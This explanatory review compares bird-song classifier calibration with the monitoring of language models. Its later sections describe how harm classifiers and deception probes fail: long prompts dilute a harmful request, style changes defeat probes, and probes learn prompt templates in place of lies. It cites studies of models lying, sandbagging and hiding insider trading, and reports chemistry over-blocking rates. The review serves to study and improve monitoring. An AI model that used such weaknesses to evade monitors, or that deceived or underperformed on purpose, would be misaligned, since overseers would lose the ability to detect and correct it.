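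The table gives the signed calibration error in percentage points, averaged over species with more weight for common ones. A positive value means overconfidence. The last three columns show individual collections.

| Classifier | All collections pooled | SSW | SNE | UHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perch v2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −6.0 | −15.9 |
| ConvNeXt-BS | −1.1 | −1.9 | −7.0 | −16.1 |
| AudioProtoPNet | +4.4 | +11.9 | +8.0 | −1.2 |
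| BirdMAE | +7.0 | +18.8 | +15.6 | +1.8 |

Perch and ConvNeXt-BS were underconfident in every collection, while the other two models were mostly overconfident. One of those two, AudioProtoPNet, ranked clips best overall, so good ranking again did not guarantee good calibration.

Perch's unsigned error ranged from 1.4 to 22.5 points in the individual collections but was 0.9 points on the pooled data. Pooling probably lowers the error because it adds many clips from places where a species does not live, and a low score there is nearly always right. The amount of song may also affect the error. POW, the collection with the largest error, has about 2,550 labelled calls per hour, compared with 180 in SSW, and Perch's error for a species tended to rise with the number of its calls.

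An average can also hide overconfidence among the high scores. In two tropical collections, PER and NES, ConvNeXt-BS was underconfident on average, but its reliability diagram mostly showed overconfidence. The average and the diagram can disagree because only the average gives more weight to score ranges with more predictions. A user who looks only at high-scoring reports needs the diagram or, better, a sample of those reports.

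The researchers then recalibrated the classifiers in two ways. Fitting one correction for all species on POW and applying it elsewhere gave mixed results. In UHH, Platt scaling changed AudioProtoPNet's error from −1.2 to −12.4 points. Fitting a separate correction for each species on the first ten minutes of each collection worked much better. AudioProtoPNet's error in SSW went from +11.9 to −1.2 points, and Perch's in UHH from −15.9 to −2.2, but ConvNeXt-BS in UHH hardly improved, from −16.1 to −15.5.

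Ten minutes of labels can therefore help a lot, but they cannot correct the errors for every species. A rare bird may not sing in that time, and a confusable species may not become active until later in the day or year. Errors can also cancel out, leaving a signed error near zero.

### Calibration learned from a worldwide dataset

Labelling even ten minutes of audio takes an expert who knows the local birds. Sajja and colleagues tested whether labels from elsewhere could replace local ones. They fitted Platt scaling separately for 1,147 species in WABAD, a labelled collection from 72 sites around the world, and averaged the slopes and intercepts. They then applied this single correction to every species in two other collections, one from 39 sites in eastern Australia and one from 104 sites in the northeastern United States.

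Their error measure counts every occupied score bin equally. Ordinary calibration error weights bins by their number of predictions, so it would mostly reflect the lowest scores, because any one species is silent in nearly all clips. Schwinger and colleagues used the ordinary weighting, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Classifier and correction | Error, Australia | Error, North America |
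|---|---|---|
| Perch, none | 0.550 | 0.614 |
| Perch, worldwide average | 0.315 | 0.216 |
| Perch, adjusted for each species | 0.327 | 0.318 |
| Perch, local labels | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| BirdNET, none | 0.284 | 0.169 |
| BirdNET, worldwide average | 0.225 | 0.078 |
| BirdNET, local labels | 0.053 | 0.051 |

The worldwide correction helped both classifiers in both regions. Perch improved greatly, partly because its uncorrected scores were poor, since they came from applying a sigmoid to a classifier trained with softmax. Even after correction, its scores were off by an average of 32 percentage points per bin in Australia and 22 in North America.

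The results with local labels are a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same labels. In North America, this correction also made Perch worse at ranking clips, lowering its AUROC from 0.930 to 0.834. About a quarter of the species there had fewer than 20 labelled examples, and for such species the fitted slope was often negative, which reverses the ranking.

The species-specific version predicts each species' slope and intercept from how many recordings of it Perch trained on and how similar it is to other species. Together these explained only 18% of the variation in WABAD. In Australia, this version brought the scores for individual species closer to the locally fitted ones, and the top-scoring species was present in 78.5% of clips with birds, up from 77.8%, but the calibration error rose slightly. In North America, it did worse than the simple average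 on all three measures.

The similarity measure is a weak test of whether confusable species cause miscalibration. It measures how often Perch predicts two species in the same clips, which can happen because they sing together or because Perch confuses them. On its own, it explained 5% of the variation.

### Geographic priors

A geographic prior estimates how likely a species is at a given place and time of year before anyone analyses the sound. BirdNET comes with a model that calculates this from latitude, longitude and week. The simplest way to use the prior is to exclude unlikely species. In Munich, this raised the average F1 across all settings from 0.47 to 0.57. Gothenburg's list of 343 local species worked similarly, but it still left 146 falsely detected species.

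Sajja and colleagues instead combined the prior with the sound score. Their preferred formula is simplest in terms of odds:

combined odds = odds from sound × odds from location / average location odds

Suppose the sound score is 90% and the prior for the species averages 20% across sites. At a site where the prior is 1%, the combined probability is 27%. At a site where the prior is 20%, the combined probability stays at 90%. An older method multiplies the sound score by the site's prior, which gives 18% at the second site even though the location is no evidence against the species.

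After the worldwide correction, adding the prior with the odds formula reduced BirdNET's error from 0.225 to 0.039 in Australia and from 0.078 to 0.032 in North America. Perch's error fell from 0.315 to 0.130 in Australia and from 0.216 to 0.188 in North America. However, the prior lowered the accuracy of the top choice in Australia, from 78% to 69% for Perch and from 67% to 60% for BirdNET. The prior could not replace calibration, since Perch's error stayed above 0.45 when the researchers skipped the worldwide correction.

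The odds formula assumes that sound and location are independent evidence given the target's presence or absence. A similar-sounding species breaks this assumption, because location also affects which other birds are singing when the target is absent. The bird detector's target is equally common at both sites, so a prior for the target would not change a 90% score at the second site. Only 28% of reports there are right. A prior for the similar-sounding species could help, but the formula covers only one species at a time.

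### Evidence on pairs of similar species

There is little direct evidence on how often these classifiers confuse two particular species at a shared site. In one case from Gothenburg, BirdNET reported a Firecrest, but the ornithologist identified the bird as a Goldcrest, a close relative. The Goldcrest is in the final dataset only because of this correction.

In the Spanish study, Bota and colleagues checked 311 reports of the Short-toed Treecreeper, which shares the area with the very similar Common Treecreeper. They found 38 false reports but did not test whether the Common Treecreeper caused them. All 81 checked reports with scores above 0.5 were correct, so any confusion at high scores was probably uncommon in those two forests.

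A direct test would run BirdNET on labelled songs of the Common Treecreeper and count how often it reports the Short-toed Treecreeper. Repeating this at several sites would show whether the error rate is similar across them. None of these studies did this. The lapwing study identified the species that triggered its false reports, but only at one station.

### Models of which sites a species occupies

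Ecologists often need to know which sites have a species, not which clips. An occupancy model estimates this from repeated surveys. If a share ψ of sites has the species and a recorder detects it there with probability p each week, the chance of no report at a site in n weeks is:

1 − ψ + ψ × (1 − p)ⁿ

The model can therefore estimate how many occupied sites had no reports. Its standard form treats every report as correct, so the researchers must remove false reports first.

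Barry, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion*, took this approach with owls in California's Sierra Nevada. They used a version of BirdNET specially trained for their species and set thresholds to keep the expected false positive rate below 1% per week. If FP is the hourly rate and a week has n hours of recording, the weekly rate is:

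1 − (1 − FP)ⁿ

With 84 hours a week, keeping the weekly rate below 1% requires an hourly rate below about 0.012%, or one in 8,400 hours. The researchers reviewed at least 200 hours per species each year. Finding no errors in 200 hours would rule out only hourly rates above 1.5%, and at that rate most weeks would have a false report. The 1% figure therefore depends heavily on the logistic regression behind it. The researchers set new thresholds after changing microphones. To get more detections for the analysis, they also checked reports by hand for pygmy and flammulated owls, whose false positive rates were 15% and 42%.

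A weekly false-positive rate of 1% can matter when a species is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites have an owl, and a recorder at each of those sites detects it in half of all weeks. Over five weeks, about 97 of the occupied sites and 44 of the 900 empty ones get at least one report. A standard model would estimate that at least 14% of sites are occupied, when the true figure is 10%.

Some occupancy models allow for this by including a false positive rate q. After k weeks with a report and n − k without one, the odds that a site is occupied are:

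ψ/(1 − ψ) × (p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In the owl example, the model estimates a 27% chance that a site is occupied if it has a report in one week out of five, and a 97% chance if it has reports in two.

This works if false reports are independent from week to week, as they might be when a passing vehicle or a creaking branch causes them. But a confusable species that lives at the site can cause false reports week after week. If 100 of the empty sites had a similar owl that triggered a report in half of all weeks, their records would look just like those of the occupied sites, and the model would estimate about 20% occupancy. No formula can separate the two groups from the reports alone. An expert could tell them apart by listening to a few high-scoring clips from each site with reports, which is far less work than checking every report.

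## Classifiers that monitor language models

Companies that run language models use classifiers to catch harmful requests, and researchers are testing others to detect deception by the model itself. As with the ecologists' detector, the target is rare and some harmless traffic closely resembles it. Developers often produce the training examples by prompting a language model, so a classifier can learn to rely on traces of the prompts as a shortcut.

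### Text classifiers and probes

A text classifier, usually a language model fine-tuned for the task, scores the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics, and used a language model to generate training examples for each topic. One classifier checks the prompt. Another updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold, so a single high score anywhere in a long answer is enough to block it.

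A probe is a classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit, and converts the logit into a score with the sigmoid function. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of one 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

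The table lists the main ways in which these monitors can go wrong.

| Intended target | What the classifier may report instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Legitimate technical questions | A student asks how a famous data breach worked |
| Deception | Fiction and role-play | A model writes dialogue for a dishonest character |
| Either of these | The prompt template behind the training examples | A model answers truthfully after a prompt that the training data used only for lies |

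### False positives by subject

Sharma and colleagues measured how often their classifiers blocked general conversations and harmless chemistry.

| Inputs | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

The first two figures include only refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations. MMLU and GPQA are sets of exam-style questions. GPQA's questions are much harder, at about PhD level.

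If half the questions to a chemistry department's assistant resembled MMLU and half resembled GPQA, the classifiers would block about 14% of them, compared with 0.38% of general traffic.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that judging advanced chemistry takes more expertise than the classifier has. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both question sets at the same detection rate. They therefore expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

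Gaps in the training data may also contribute. The constitution's harmless topics include cooking, cleaning products and high-school laboratory work, but little research-level synthesis. In early experiments, the researchers reduced false positives by adding topics that a previous version had wrongly blocked, much as the ecologists could add labelled clips of the similar species. Such examples help only if their labels are right. The researchers left out one batch of supposedly harmless examples because they were too close to the harmful topics and made the training data noisier.

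Cunningham and colleagues describe the next version of the system, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Much of the drop probably comes from different thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues built a system of the older type and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused 0.073% of real traffic.

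The 0.05% is also an average over all traffic. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic, a 5% false positive rate on chemistry alone would produce it. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so the difference between subjects probably remains, at least in the first stage.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many legitimate requests resemble these, because security professionals and students ask similar questions. DeepMind trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, including harmless ones about security. Some of the test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly of computer code.

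The first three columns of figures are false positive rates. The last is the share of attacks the classifier missed when the harmful request was part of a long prompt.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Security questions | Long code prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
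| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 1.9% | 17.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-average probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

An attention probe uses a weighted average that gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a full language model that received each prompt with instructions to classify it.

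Every classifier in the table had a much higher false positive rate on security questions than on ordinary prompts. Among the classifiers tested on their own, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the security questions. These mistakes hardly affect the overall error, which gives false positives on ordinary prompts 25 times as much weight. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 149 security questions, so differences of a few points between classifiers may be due to chance.

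The long prompts caused a different problem. If a probe averages its scores over 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. Using the highest score instead catches the request, but gives harmless text many more chances to cause a false alarm. If each 10-token stretch of harmless code has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, then 90,000 independent stretches have about a 9% chance of producing at least one. BirdNET falsely detected species in its long Gothenburg survey for the same reason.

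The rolling-average probe is a compromise that uses the highest weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens. It handled long prompts well without being trained on any. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. No classifier they tested was best under every shift.

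In one study, a probe was combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the 8% of prompts where the probe was unsure. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. Like other safeguards for doubtful cases, this arrangement does not recheck confident errors. In Anthropic's system, a text classifier checks everything a probe flags, so it can correct the probe's confident false alarms but not its confident misses.

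### One probe for many kinds of deception

To train a deception probe, researchers commonly tell a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then insert the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learns to identify which instruction the model received from its activations. Such probes have reached AUROCs above 0.96 on some tests, but *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

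Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a single probe could detect many kinds of deception, using the language model Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. They compared the default instructions with dozens of alternatives, many of which targeted a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

| Test data | AUROC, default probe | AUROC, best matched probe |
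|---|---|---|
| Game in which the model must lie convincingly | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The matched probes averaged 0.797 and the best single probe averaged 0.721, so matching the probe to the kind of deception helped more than finding better general instructions. But the researchers chose each matched probe after seeing how all the candidates did on that dataset, so 0.797 is an upper limit. In further tests on synthetic data, they chose the probe in advance from the known type of deception, and it often beat the default.

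Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained less than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but the result is also consistent with the probes detecting the instruction itself.

Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within a dataset, though some of that information may be specific to how the dataset was made.

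In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for information that transfers across datasets. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROC ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95.

Using only 7 to 14 well-chosen principal components, the main directions in which the activations vary, raised the role-play probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. The role-play data therefore contained a usable signal, but the ordinary probe gave too much weight to features that did not generalize.

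Choosing these components required labelled examples from the new datasets. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without those labels, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

### Changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how probes respond to changes in writing style. He instructed four sizes of the Gemma 3 model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On ordinary answers, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the models answered in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each, probes on the largest model fell to chance.

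Kumar next added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters. The original probes therefore failed because style never varied independently of honesty in their training data, not because of a fixed limit of linear probes.

### A shared template

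Near-perfect results can also come from a confound that the training and test data share. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on lies about geography, science or history and tested each on the other two subjects. All six tests gave an AUROC of 1.0. Nyoma points out that every lie came from the same role-play template, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probes may have detected the prompt format rather than a general sign of lying.

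| | Role-play prompt | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 36 | 0 |
| Honest answers | 0 | 36 |

A program that checked only whether the prompt mentioned a fiction game would also score 1.0 in all six tests. The design confounds deception with role-play as completely as the 1,152 chest X-rays confounded collapsed lungs with drains. Changing the subject from geography to history cannot separate deception from role-play, because the template stays the same.

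Nyoma proposes training on one format of lie and testing on another. In a related experiment, probes transferred to other language model families with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the format of the lies also changed, which suggests that the higher score depended partly on the format.

Another experiment took both the lies and the truthful answers from games, so they no longer differed in whether the model was playing a game or answering a direct question. A measure of the complexity of the model's internal activity separated them perfectly, on 24 facts in one model and 11 in another. But the instructions still differed, since one told the model to mislead the user and the other told it to help a teammate.

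Kumar found a similar problem in his own data. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes distinguished these examples from honest ones as well as they distinguished real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model. They were therefore detecting the state that the instruction produced, whether or not the answer was false. Kumar notes that this state could be an intention to deceive or just a response to the prompt. The same doubt applies to the recovery on unseen styles if a probe can learn to recognise the instruction's effect in any style.

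Synthetic training examples can introduce a new shortcut for a classifier to learn. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used a language model to write extra spam emails for training a spam probe. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real emails. With 10 or 20 times as many examples, performance fell, apparently because the probe began to learn the language model's writing style.

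### Narrow training data or no common signature

One explanation for these failures is that the training data were too narrow, and that deception has a common internal signature that a probe could learn from more varied examples. Another is that different kinds of deception share no signature, so no amount of variety would produce a universal probe.

Kumar's tests between kinds of deception seem at first to support the second explanation. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model.

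| Training data | Instructed false answers | Role-play | Contradicting its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicting its own beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on and mostly poor on the others. Using the layer that worked best for the new kind did not help. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions of the activations as models grow.

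Unrelated signatures should give AUROCs near 0.5, but a value of 0.15 means that honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. The probe had probably learned a feature whose link with deception was reversed in the new data, which can happen with a shortcut. Narrow training data could also explain the failures, because each of these probes was trained on only one kind of deception.

Kumar also rejects the idea of a single direction for deception, because probes limited to the first principal component had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. This is weak evidence, since a linear probe always uses a single direction and the full probes reached at least 0.998. The result shows only that the direction in which activations vary most is not the one that best separates the two classes.

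The recovery after training on varied styles supports the first explanation, as do the transferable components that Yoo and Skapars found, but neither result covers every kind of deception. A stronger test would train one probe on several kinds and test it on a kind absent from its training data, with honest and deceptive examples in the same formats throughout. If the probe still failed as the training data became more varied, a signature shared by all kinds of deception would look less likely.

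The explanations also lead to different advice. If the data are too narrow, developers should add honest fiction, honest role-play and lies in many formats. If there is no common signature, they should use a separate probe for each kind of deception that matters to the user, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend. However, false alarms from separate probes add up, so five probes that each flag 1% of honest answers would together flag up to 5%.

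In both cases, developers would still have to choose a threshold and measure the false positive rate on each kind of harmless text, because an AUROC provides neither. Suppose a probe detects 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 30% of honest fiction but only 1% of other honest answers. Here are the results for 100,000 answers in two invented settings, if one answer in 1,000 is deceptive.

| | Coding assistant | Story-writing app |
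|---|---|---|
| Fiction as a share of honest answers | 1% | 80% |
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 1,289 | 24,176 |
| Precision | 6.5% | 0.4% |

A shift monitor like Leong's would probably raise an alarm if the probe moved from the coding assistant to the story-writing app, but someone would still have to read a sample of the flagged answers.
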